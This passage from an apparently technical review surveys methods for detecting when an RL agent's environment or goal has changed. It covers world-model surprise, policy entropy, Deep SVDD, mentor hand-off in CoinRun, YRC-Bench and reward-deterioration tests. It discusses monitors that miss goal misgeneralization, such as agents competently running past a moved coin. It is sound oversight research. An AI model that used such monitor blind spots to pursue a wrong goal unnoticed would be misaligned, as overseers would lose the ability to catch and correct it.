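The KL test had the highest or joint highest AUROC on 32 of the 41 changes. It did no better than chance at detecting changes to the quadruped's joint damping, and RIQN was usually better at detecting mild noise. In DoorKey, the KL test scored lowest of the three on the lava, which is an obvious danger to the agent.

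The test's performance also depends on the type of world model. With a transformer-based model, its AUROC on the three Freeway changes was 0.68 to 0.88, compared with at least 0.98 with DreamerV2.

Black cars and invisible cars were equally easy to detect, although a player needs to know where the cars are, not their colour. A network trained on coloured cars might still react badly to black ones. The paper does not report how much return the agents lost, so it is unclear from these results whether the test is selective for changes that matter for reward.

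Zollicoffer and colleagues also compared the model's surprise with the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly prefers one. The two were weakly related throughout training, whether or not the detector flagged a change. A surprising image therefore does not necessarily make the policy less certain about which action to take. It may still have changed which action the policy strongly preferred, since entropy does not measure that.

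### An experiment with a disabled goal

In one experiment, FakeGoal, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal object in a grid with a door, so that reaching the goal no longer completed the task. They counted a transition as truly novel only if the agent interacted with this fake goal, a definition they call tentative.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| KL test | 0.49 |
| Reconstruction baseline | 0.46 |
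| RIQN | 0.21 |
| KL test, agent trained from both sides of the map | 0.91 |

The KL test's first alarms mostly involved the door. In training, the agent always went from the left side of the map to the goal on the right, so it never needed to look back at the door from the far side. In the changed environment it did see this view, which the world model predicted badly. Zollicoffer and colleagues suspect the cause was an image that seemed to show nothing beyond the open door.

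They then trained an agent from both sides of the map before disabling the goal, and accuracy rose to 0.91. This is good evidence that gaps in the training data had caused most of the errors, because the test stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence that the test recognises changes to a goal. Reaching the goal normally ends an episode in MiniGrid, the software behind these grids, so the world model had no experience of the step that follows. A detector could flag that step because the image is unfamiliar, without using the missing reward. It could detect the change this way only after the agent had reached the goal.

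The comparison with the other detectors is also incomplete, because the paper reports no results for them after training from both sides. The experiment included no harmless change, such as a repainted goal. Finally, disabling a goal differs from moving it, because regret is zero if the map has no other goal, as in the corridor with its goal removed.

### Views that the policy never needed

The door illustrates a general coverage problem. A world model learns from data that the policy collects, and as the policy improves, it follows fewer routes. Anything away from those routes can look novel later, even if it was there throughout training. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider such an alarm technically correct, because the model has not learned about that part of the environment, but they leave open whether it should count as a detection. For an operator looking for changes that affect reward,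 it is a false alarm, because the back of a door does not alter the best action.

Training from both sides worked because the experimenters knew which view was missing. A more general approach is to give the agent a bonus for exploring. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) calculates this bonus by adding an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the current image to the error in the predicted next latent state. The bonus draws the agent towards places where its models make large errors, so the resulting data should have fewer gaps. But the bonus does not depend on the task, so in a large environment the agent could spend much of its time on views it will never need.

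### Acting to expose a change

Limited coverage can also hide a change. If an agent never uses one of its motors on its normal route, a fault in that motor doesn't affect its observations. In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) therefore built an agent that performs experiments before deciding whether its environment has changed.

The agent trains in many environments where some physical properties vary, such as the mass of a block, and others stay constant, such as the condition of the robot's motors. The detector should ignore new values of the properties that varied and raise an alarm only when a property that was constant changes. Either kind of change could often explain a single failure. For instance, a robot may fail to lift a block because the block is heavy or because a motor is broken.

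GalilAI first collects the training environments that most resemble the new one, such as those with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions that splits the resulting observations into two well-separated groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$, by maximising

$$\min_{\text{between groups}} d \;-\; \max_{\text{within } C_1} d \;-\; \max_{\text{within } C_2} d$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sequences of observations. If the new environment ends up alone in its group, GalilAI raises an alarm.

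Suppose the robot lifts three heavy blocks from training by 2, 2 and 3 cm, and the new block by 2 cm. The best split isolates the block that rose 3 cm and scores 1. If the robot moves an empty finger instead, the finger might travel 10, 10 and 11 cm in the training environments but only 4 cm in the new one. Splitting off the new environment then scores 6 − 1 − 0 = 5. The search therefore selects this action, which shows that the motor is at fault.

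In simulations of a three-fingered robot, GalilAI raised no false alarms and detected every change in how often the robot received observations. It was less reliable for small changes in block mass or motor damping. In tests with simulated walking and running robots, it often missed changes of 20 per cent in body mass, and small changes from normal gravity were the hardest to detect. Some of the experiments it discovered were easy to interpret. One agent let itself fall to test gravity, and others used their bodies as sails to test the wind.

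Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI only on changes to physical properties, never on changes to the goal. Its objective compares observations and ignores reward, so it would favour an experiment that exposes a harmless difference over one that exposes a smaller but harmful one. Designers have some control, because varying wall colour in training makes the method accept new colours. Similarly, a coin's position would count as a constant property if it never varied in training. Touching the object and checking for a reward would be the natural way to test whether the goal has moved, but nothing in GalilAI's objective favours that experiment. GalilAI's experiments also require running the same actions in the comparison environments, and a head-first fall may be unacceptable on a real robot.

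### Avoiding or ignoring unfamiliar states

A planner can also use novelty to avoid situations in which its own predictions are unreliable. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as a world model. When a robot considers a sequence of actions, the autoencoder tries to reconstruct each predicted latent state $z_i$, and the planner adds the reconstruction errors $L_r^{z_i}$ to the cost:

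$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r^{z_i}$$

The term $L_g$ is the difference between the final predicted state and an image of the goal, and $w$ sets the penalty for unfamiliar states. With $w = 0.25$, a plan with $L_g = 1$ and a total reconstruction error of 10 would have an objective value of 3.5. A plan with $L_g = 3$ and an error of 1 would have a lower value, 3.25, so the planner would choose it even though it ends further from the goal.

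In simulated tests, the penalty reduced the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal from 0.391 to 0.362 for loose particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for a rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for a cloth. Each average covers only five scenes, and the results with the penalty use the best weight tried for each material. With half the best weight, the particles ended up further from the goal than with no penalty.

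Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, which they intend because the world model has not learned those states either. But if somebody moves the goal to an unfamiliar place, the penalty could discourage the robot from going there. The planner has an image of the goal, but it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar state it needs to reach from one it should avoid.

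Discarding surprising observations carries a similar risk. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) found that the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ grows with the noise in an agent's sensors. The agent in this work ignores the sensors that cause high surprise and acts on the rest, which helped simulated vehicles cope with failed cameras. But a working camera that shows a goal in an unexpected place could also cause high surprise, and the agent might then ignore the only evidence that the goal had moved.

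### The reward predictor as a detector

The KL test does not use Dreamer's reward predictor, but other researchers have used reward predictions to detect changes. In *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (2006), da Silva, Basso and colleagues used a measure based on errors in predicted states and rewards. This approach has not become standard. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways to detect anomalies with a world model, and none relies on reward.

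In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) revived the idea with DreamerV3. Their detector predicts the next 16 observations and rewards and, after those steps, compares its predictions with what happened. The reward error is the average absolute difference between predicted and received rewards, and the observation error is the same average for observations.

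Both errors rose when gravity increased by 50 per cent for a simulated walking robot and when a robot arm's elbow began turning three times as far. When something struck a quadcopter in flight, the observation error rose sharply in both the simulated and the real test, but the reward error rose only slightly in simulation and fell slightly when the experimenters hit the real quadcopter with a broomstick. The reward came mainly from passing waypoints, so the size of the reward error depended on how far away the next waypoint was. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that their method detects abnormal situations but cannot interpret them.

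A later system, described in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), raises an alarm when its error in predicting either reward or observations is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It monitors both because reward may arrive rarely or late, while observation errors do not measure the effect on the task. In one test, putting socks on a model car's rear wheels reduced its reward by about 20 per cent but hardly raised the average observation error. The error in the car's angular velocity rose sharply, but averaging over all the observed quantities hid the rise.

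Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is uncertain wherever the world model makes large errors. The weak link between surprise and policy entropy in DreamerV2 gives some reason to doubt this. Domberg and Schildbach tested changes to motors and friction, as well as the move from simulation to reality, but left changes to the reward function for future work.

The seven-cell corridor shows how reward errors might change when the goal moves. Suppose the predictor has learned that stepping into cell 7 on the third step gives a net reward of 9, and suppose it uses nothing else in the image.

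| Change | Regret | Reward on the third step | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls recoloured | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal moved to cell 1 | 27 | −1 | 10 |
| Goal payment halved | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Second goal, worth 30, added in cell 1 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

The predictor correctly ignores the paint and detects the moved goal, but only after three wrong moves. Like a monitor that checks only for falling returns, it also detects the halved reward and misses the second goal. The detector needs a reward signal after deployment to compare with its predictions.

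## Detecting change from the policy's outputs and internal representations

A policy network computes action probabilities at every step, so a detector can use them without a reward signal or a world model. If the agent spreads its probability more evenly in unfamiliar situations, that spread could trigger an alarm. A detector can also read the network's internal activations, which may change even when the chosen action does not. Both methods depend on what the agent has learned, and an agent that learned to run to the end wall may pass a coin without becoming less certain of its next action.

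### Scores computed from the action probabilities

The last layer of a policy network gives each action $a$ a number $z_a$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The entropy of the policy measures how evenly it spreads these probabilities:

$$H(\pi(o)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \ln \pi(a \mid o)$$

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely. Other scores use the highest probability, the margin between the two highest probabilities, the highest logit, or the energy score $\ln \sum_a e^{z_a}$. A detector raises an alarm when entropy is high or when one of the other scores is low.

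The table shows how these scores might behave for three images of the seven-cell corridor.

| Image | Logits (right, left) | Probability of right | Entropy | Margin | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 4.02 |
| New image, same preference | 2, −2 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 2.02 |
| New image, weaker preference | 1, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.51 |

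When the logits fall from 4 and 0 to 2 and −2, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Only the highest logit and the energy score change. The usual training methods depend on the policy only through its probabilities, so they do not directly control the overall level of the logits. A fall in that level therefore may or may not indicate an unfamiliar image.

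With two actions, entropy, margin and highest probability always rank images in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, but with more actions the rankings can differ. A detector can also use the probability of the action the agent samples as its score. In the training image, the agent samples "left" about once in 56 steps, and this probability then drops from 0.98 to 0.02 although nothing has changed.

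High entropy can be harmless. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) analysed a CoinRun agent with nine actions, three of which did nothing. An agent waiting for an enemy to pass could split its probability evenly between those three without losing reward. Its entropy would be $\ln 3$, half the maximum of $\ln 9$. Training often includes a bonus for high entropy, which encourages such splits.

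A policy can also have low entropy while making a serious mistake. If the corridor policy goes right with probability 0.98 wherever the goal is, its entropy stays at 0.09 after the goal moves to cell 1. The detector then raises no alarm, while the agent loses about 27 points.

### Policy entropy on unfamiliar CoinRun levels

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed a detector called PEOC that uses entropy alone. They reasoned that the best behaviour is mostly non-random, so training should lower the entropy in the states it covers. If every training state $s_i$ had lower entropy than every other state $s_o$,

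$$H(\pi(s_i)) < H(\pi(s_o)),$$

then some threshold would separate them perfectly. They expected the two groups to overlap in practice.

Forty agents trained on CoinRun for 2.5 million time steps, each on its own set of four levels. Only the eight that reached the maximum return of 10 were used in the detection test. Images from an agent's own four levels counted as familiar. The out-of-distribution images came from the agent playing levels from the unrestricted generator, with a new level for every run. Each test set contained about 10,000 images of each kind.

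The coin stayed at the far right in all these levels, so the test measured whether entropy detects unfamiliar layouts and scenery. It did not directly measure detection of moved goals.

Many of the new levels probably mattered for reward, because an agent trained on so few levels tends to fail on others. Sedlmeier and colleagues did not report returns on the new levels, but Hilton and colleagues, using larger training sets, measured how often agents completed levels they had not trained on. Their agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9 per cent of those levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed just over 99 per cent of new ones. The same unfamiliar level could therefore be a reward-relevant change for a PEOC agent and a nuisance change for an agent with ordinary training.

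The comparison included an autoencoder and two detectors, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, that train against artificial outliers.

| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the final policy | 0.63 |

The entropy of the final policy, the one an operator would deploy, was the worst detector, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.76 across the eight agents. The best detector used a copy of the policy saved after a single update. That copy had hardly begun to learn which actions earn reward, so knowledge of the task is unlikely to explain the detector's advantage. With only four training levels, even a nearly random function of the image might distinguish their scenery from that of most other levels.

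Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest a different explanation. The network may first learn general features of the images and later concentrate on the features that help it earn reward, which may be less useful for detection. If so, training the agent for longer could make its policy a worse detector. The average entropy fell during training, as they had predicted, but it may have fallen on the new levels too.

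They also ask whether a detector can distinguish new states that the policy handles well from new states where it fails, a question close to selectivity. A detector that could do this would be far more useful. Their experiment could not measure this ability because it gave both kinds of state the same label.

### Distance from a learned centre

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, does not look at the policy's preferences. It trains a separate network $\phi$ to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a fixed point $c$:

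$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are inputs from unchanged episodes and $W$ is the network's weights. Training usually adds a penalty on large weights. The network learns to map familiar inputs into a small hypersphere, a sphere in many dimensions. A new input's anomaly score is its distance from the centre. If familiar images are typically 1 unit from the centre and a new one is 5 units away, almost any reasonable threshold would flag it.

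This training makes $\phi$ discard the differences among familiar images. CoinRun's layouts and backgrounds vary between training levels, but the coin is always at the end. Deep SVDD could therefore learn to ignore familiar variation in scenery and still respond to a coin in the wrong place. But nothing in its objective requires the output to depend on the coin's position. A misplaced coin is small and may change the output very little, while a background that never appeared in training may change it a lot.

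It also matters when an anomaly appears. According to Hilton and colleagues, coins never appear in the left half of the image in ordinary CoinRun, because the character stays in the centre and collects the coin on reaching it. A coin in the left half would be an obvious anomaly, but the agent has already run past the coin by then. Before that, the coin is in the right half, where training images also show coins, and only its surroundings are unusual.

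A detector can apply Deep SVDD to the raw image $x$ or to the agent's features $h(x)$, the activations of a hidden layer. The features are more compact and leave out much of the irrelevant detail, but they may leave out relevant detail too. If two images, one with a displaced coin and one without, produce the same features, then $\phi(h(x))$ is the same for both, and no threshold can separate them.

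### Asking a mentor for help when the coin has moved

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of score on the moved-coin levels. They used proximal policy optimization to train a weak agent on ordinary CoinRun, where it learned to run to the right, and an expert agent on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its detector raised an alarm, the expert chose the action for that time step.

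The game had no penalty for asking for help, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Trinh and colleagues instead compared the average reward of different detectors when each asked for help on the same share of time steps.

Five detectors used the weak agent's action distribution:

- the highest probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the sampled action
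- the logit of the sampled action
- the entropy.

Two more used Deep SVDD, one on the raw image and the other on the activations of the policy's penultimate layer. The thresholds for all seven were percentiles of the scores in ordinary CoinRun. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the weak agent would ask for help on 20 per cent of steps in unchanged levels.

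With the action-based scores, the agent received help on nearly the same percentage of steps as the percentile at which the threshold was set. If this holds for the moved-coin levels, as the description implies, the scores were distributed almost exactly as in training, and a per-step AUROC would be about 0.5, the level of chance. This is a rough estimate, because the expert's actions change which states the agent visits, but it suggests that moving the coin hardly changed the policy's overall uncertainty.

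The change did affect where the uncertainty occurred. Most requests for help came when the character had reached the right-hand wall, and the weak agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the policy, like a transition model, has no training data for this situation, because an ordinary episode would already have ended.

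All five action-based scores improved on the weak agent playing alone, even with very few requests to the expert, and they did not differ significantly from one another. A request at the wall can help because the expert can lead the character back towards the coin. But a request that comes only at the end of the level is too late to prevent a mistake the expert cannot undo.

Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the action-based scores when it used the policy's features, but only barely when it used raw images, possibly because the coin fills few pixels compared with the ground and background.

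### Random requests

In the most important baseline, the weak agent used no detector and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. This baseline significantly outperformed all the action-based scores and did about as well as the Deep SVDD detectors.

Asking for help at random can work better than using a detector. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, the character is near the coin for ten of them, and the agent asks for help on 10 per cent of steps. With random requests, the expert acts at least once near the coin in $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, of episodes. A detector that makes all 20 requests at the wall gives the expert no chance to act when the character first passes the coin.

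Trinh and colleagues suspect that spreading requests in this way explains the result, because the expert can guide the character before it makes a mistake. The feature-based Deep SVDD detector also triggered requests for help throughout the level, and they found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of a displaced coin. Its advantage over the action-based scores may therefore come entirely from the timing of its requests.

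The experiment did not include a nuisance change, such as a new background with the coin in its usual place, so it cannot show whether any detector responded more to the coin than to scenery. That comparison matters only for detectors that respond to the coin, since the others cannot be usefully selective.

### Two reference policies trained on the changed levels

To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the moved-coin levels. At each step, a reference policy chose whether the weak agent or the expert would act, and learned from the resulting rewards. One policy received the raw image and the other the weak agent's penultimate-layer features. Real detectors could not train this way, because the designer would not have the changed levels in advance.

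Both reference policies did far better than every detector and better than random requests. They even did better than the expert playing alone on the kind of levels it had trained on. They differed in when they called the expert.

| Input to the reference policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

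The image-based policy asked for help only when a coin was present, and did so consistently when the coin was in the middle of the level. The image therefore contains enough information to find the displaced coin, and a network can learn to use that information. Unlike the detectors, this policy received reward from the changed levels. That reward rules out "reach the right end" as the goal, so the underdetermination argument does not apply to this policy.

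The feature-based policy's requests for help did not appear to depend on the coin's location. They tended to occur near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the displaced coins lay on ledges, so calling the expert there often led to the coin. The policy achieved a good average reward by responding to a feature of the terrain, so such a reward is weak evidence that a detector recognises the change.

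### Do CoinRun agents represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues infer from the feature-based policy's behaviour that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This would explain why no detector that uses that state detected the change. They conclude that any untrained rule for asking for help would have the same limit with such an agent.

The inference is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. A policy can ignore information in its input, especially if another strategy already earns a high reward. Asking near ledges was such a strategy, so training put little pressure on the policy to extract a faint signal about the coin. The request rates are also inconclusive. The policy asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent, which could mean that its features carried some information about the coin, or equally that images with and without a coin differ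 in other ways, such as how close the character is to a ledge.

Other evidence suggests that CoinRun agents do detect coins in ordinary levels. Hilton and colleagues trained an agent for about 2 billion time steps and studied the third of its five convolutional layers, the layers that process the image. They divided the critic's value estimate among the activations of that layer. If $A(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$, the attribution is

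$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so each is one activation's share of the estimate. Hilton and colleagues then grouped activations that tended to contribute together. One group responded strongly to coins, and coins usually received positive attribution.

A mistake by the agent supports this reading. The critic's estimate of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

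Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that attribution cannot fully separate the coin from the wall. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two versions would give almost the same estimates in training, but different ones if somebody moved the coin.

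Hilton and colleagues obtained stronger evidence for other objects by editing the network. They removed the direction corresponding to buzzsaws, a type of obstacle, from the activations to blind the agent to them. The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures stayed about the same. The same kind of edit for enemies moving left raised losses to them from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. These results show that the agent used the features to choose its actions. They report no such edit for the coin.

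Koch and colleagues later tested this same agent on levels with displaced coins, and it ran past the coins, as their own agents had. The displaced coins generally received no positive attribution, and no single group of activations detected coins regardless of their surroundings. Part of the difference may arise because the changed levels used a later version of CoinRun, which lacks the small squares that show the character's speed.

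These findings fit together if the agent learned to detect a coin only in the surroundings where it always appeared. A hypothesis from Hilton and colleagues would predict this, though they call it highly unproven. They suggest that a network forms clear features at a given level of abstraction only if its training varies at that level. CoinRun varies the layout of obstacles but always puts the coin at the end of the level.

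The two studies also examined different layers of different networks. Hilton and colleagues found the coin feature in a middle layer, and the features in later layers were much harder to interpret. Trinh and colleagues used only the penultimate layer, which may contain little beyond the information needed to choose an action and estimate value. An agent could represent a displaced coin in a middle layer and lose that information by the penultimate one.

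A more direct test would use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a layer's activations, here whether the image contains a displaced coin. The test would need pairs of images that differ only in the coin, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising ledges. If a probe succeeded on a middle layer but failed on the penultimate one, a designer could apply Deep SVDD to the middle layer instead. If probes failed on every layer, the detector would have to use the image. Even if a probe succeeded, an unsupervised detector might not find the coin, because probes are trained on labelled examples.

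### Results from a broader benchmark

Results from one game and one training algorithm don't show whether policy-based scores work better elsewhere. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for comparing methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert (YRC stands for "yield and request control"). A novice agent has mastered a set of training tasks, and an expert has mastered the test tasks. A coordination rule decides at every step which of them acts, and the designer has to choose this rule without access to the expert or the test tasks.

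The first version compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid tasks from MiniGrid, eleven video games from Procgen, and five tasks from CLIPort, in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. Unlike the mentor study, it charged for help. If the expert earns an average return $\bar{G}$ in episodes of average length $\bar{L}$, each step by the expert costs

$$\alpha\,\frac{\bar{G}}{\bar{L}}$$

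with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For an expert that earns 8 points in 100 steps, 20 steps of help at $\alpha = 0.5$ would cost 0.8 points. The final score summarises the returns over several values of $\alpha$.

No method did best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on logits and probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mostly games and robot tasks.

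Trinh and colleagues found the opposite order on the moved-coin levels, perhaps because the kind of change was different. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores suffice when a change mainly affects the agent's behaviour instead of the environment's appearance. In DoorKey, the highest logit matched the reference policies after the grid grew from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 cells. In LavaGap, where a wrong step is fatal, the probability margin and a version of Deep SVDD that used the policy's features and action probabilities both came close to the reference policies. An agent in these tasks can fail because it lacks skill, which its uncertainty can reveal, whereas the CoinRun agent failed even though it still had the skills it needed.

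Deep SVDD may also have been at a disadvantage. Danesh and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings. According to an appendix, they spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores, but took the thresholds for the logit-based scores from percentiles. If nearly all scores lie between 0 and 1 and a single outlier scores 100, thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and so on would make the detector ask for help almost always or almost never. The appendix also describes asking for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, although the main text and the logic of the method require the opposite, so the rule in the code is worth checking before anyone relies on the comparison.

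The benchmark chooses thresholds by simulating the test on the training tasks, with an undertrained copy of the novice as the novice and the fully trained novice standing in for the expert. The designer also needs a rough idea of how badly the real novice does on the test tasks. In most environments, this method worked nearly as well as choosing with access to the real test, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. But the undertrained copy fails because it lacks skill, so thresholds chosen this way might work poorly for an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

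Danesh and colleagues also trained reference policies on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, including the raw observation in the input gave better results than using the novice's features or action probabilities alone. The advantage was small in MiniGrid, where observations are simple, and larger in the games and robot tasks. They conclude that training an agent only to do its task does not give it uncertainty information that another network can easily extract. This agrees with the CoinRun result and extends it to tasks where the goal had not moved.

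*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a revised version, calls this setting YRC-0 and treats the set of candidate rules and the selection among them as separate sources of error. In the first version, replacing the candidate rules with those of a reference policy substantially improved results in 10 environments, so better thresholds alone would not have closed the gap.

The first version describes no test in which only the goal moves. Its Procgen games, including CoinRun, change from an easy setting to a hard one, with more complex terrain and less predictable elements. The robot tasks introduce new object shapes and colours. But the benchmark runs its games on the modified code that Trinh and colleagues used for the moved-coin levels, so those levels should be easy to add.

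## Detecting change from reward, task cost and competing reward hypotheses

An operator who can still measure reward after deployment can check the agent's performance directly, however unfamiliar its surroundings look. New paint that doesn't change the agent's behaviour doesn't change its reward either, so it should not trigger an alarm, while a moved goal usually lowers the reward. However, the detector can't identify a change this way until the agent has lost some reward. Methods that predict failure or compare several possible goals are designed to raise the alarm sooner.

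### A statistical test for falling reward

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for whether a trained agent with a fixed policy is getting lower rewards than it did in episodes recorded before any change. The test uses only the rewards, so it needs no access to the agent's observations or networks.

The obvious statistic is the average reward, but it wastes information. In HalfCheetah, some time steps have much noisier rewards than others, and rewards hundreds of steps apart are still correlated. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat the $T$ rewards of an episode as one list, $X$, and estimate its covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ from the recordings. The matrix holds the variance of the reward at each step and the covariance between every pair of steps. For one complete episode, the test statistic is a weighted sum of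 the rewards:

$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} X$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so the weight of each step is the sum of its row in the inverse matrix. When the steps are independent, each weight is one divided by that step's variance, so noisy steps get little weight. The detector raises an alarm when $s$ falls below a threshold. The same calculation works on part of an episode or on several episodes together.

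If an episode has two independent rewards with variances of 1 and 100, a change that lowers both by 1 lowers their plain sum by 2, which is only 0.2 of that sum's standard deviation. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation of the weighted sum.

If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and a change lowers all of them by the same amount, the weighted-sum test detects the change at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. If the rewards aren't normally distributed, the weighted sum is still at least as powerful as the average when the number of episodes is large. A second version of the test handles changes that affect only part of an episode by adding up only the lowest weighted values among the time steps.

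In a summary of the work, Greenberg names two main assumptions. The episodes must be independent and come from the same distribution, and the recordings must show acceptable performance. The first assumption could easily fail outdoors, where one spell of bad weather may affect a whole day's episodes.

The detector also tests repeatedly, between 10 and 40 times per episode in the experiments, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor's solution, BFAR, draws whole episodes at random from the recordings, to preserve the correlations within each episode, and joins them into artificial runs. It then applies all the planned tests to each run and picks the threshold at which 5 per cent of runs set off an alarm.

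The experiments used agents trained on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with 100 test runs of 30 or 50 episodes for each change. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the planned 5 per cent per run. The new tests detected an increase in control cost (the penalty for using force) in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the average reward missed this change in Pendulum even when the penalty was three times the original. Reward variance in Pendulum differed by up to five orders of magnitude between time steps, so a few noisy steps dominated the average. In HalfCheetah, the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added mostly noise.

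The main HalfCheetah tests used 10,000 recorded episodes, but 300 were enough for reasonable results. A reward monitor can also detect the control-cost change, which a detector that uses only observations, transitions or action probabilities would miss. The policy does not observe the penalty, so its actions and the observations stay the same.

### Lower reward with the same best actions

As with the halved payment in the corridor, reward can fall while the best actions stay the same. If episodes have a fixed length, a new fee that subtracts the same amount from every reward lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so it is a nuisance change. The weighted test is also provably best at detecting this kind of change, and Greenberg and Mannor mention changes in constant costs as one source of a uniform decline.

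A higher control cost is different, because a policy that used less force would lose less reward. The best actions probably change, but the experiments measured only the reward, not how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided. An operator could estimate this by occasionally running a backup controller in the agent's place. If the backup also earns less than before, the environment may simply have become harsher. If it earns more than the agent, the agent could have done better.

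The weighting can also set off an alarm when total reward has gone up. With a shorter pole in Pendulum, the average reward rose, but the rewards at a few heavily weighted steps fell and the test detected the change. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as an advantage, since the test may catch a small change before it becomes harmful. An operator who wants alarms only for lost reward would call it a false alarm. A longer pole slightly raised the heavily weighted rewards while others fell, and the weighted tests did badly. Greenberg and Mannor recommend running the partial version alongside two standard tests, one of them on the average. This combination never did much worse than the best of its three tests.

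### When reward arrives once per episode

The three test environments give a reward at every step, whereas CoinRun gives only one per level. An agent that runs past a displaced coin receives zero reward at that moment, as it did at nearly every step in training. The missing reward becomes noticeable only after the agent would normally have collected the coin, which is too late to stop it running past.

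The weighted test would also need adapting. No training episode earned any reward at the early steps, so the variance of the reward at those steps is zero, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the weights cannot be computed. Averaging the rewards over groups of 10 to 25 steps, as Greenberg and Mannor did for other reasons, would not help if the first groups still contained only zeros. A simpler solution is to record whether each level ended in success.

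Late alarms can still be useful, because a lasting change affects many episodes and an alarm after the first few failures can prevent the rest. Agents with ordinary training fail on about 1 per cent of unfamiliar CoinRun levels, while the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed the coin in 41 per cent of levels with random coin positions. If two failures in five levels triggered an alarm, about one group of five in a thousand would do so at the 1 per cent failure rate, compared with 68 per cent of groups at the 41 per cent rate. At the higher rate, the second failure would come after about five levels on average. These rates come from different agents, so the result is only a rough guide. Detection would be faster if the agent bumped into the coin by accident less often.

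Greenberg and Mannor also note that their test works on any signal recorded over repeated episodes. A designer could therefore replace a sparse reward with something measurable at every step, such as progress towards the goal. But the substitute has to measure progress on the real task. In CoinRun, for example, distance travelled to the right would increase steadily even if the agent kept running past coins.

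Neither answer helps where a single failure is unacceptable, as with a self-driving car.

### A limit on cost proved during training

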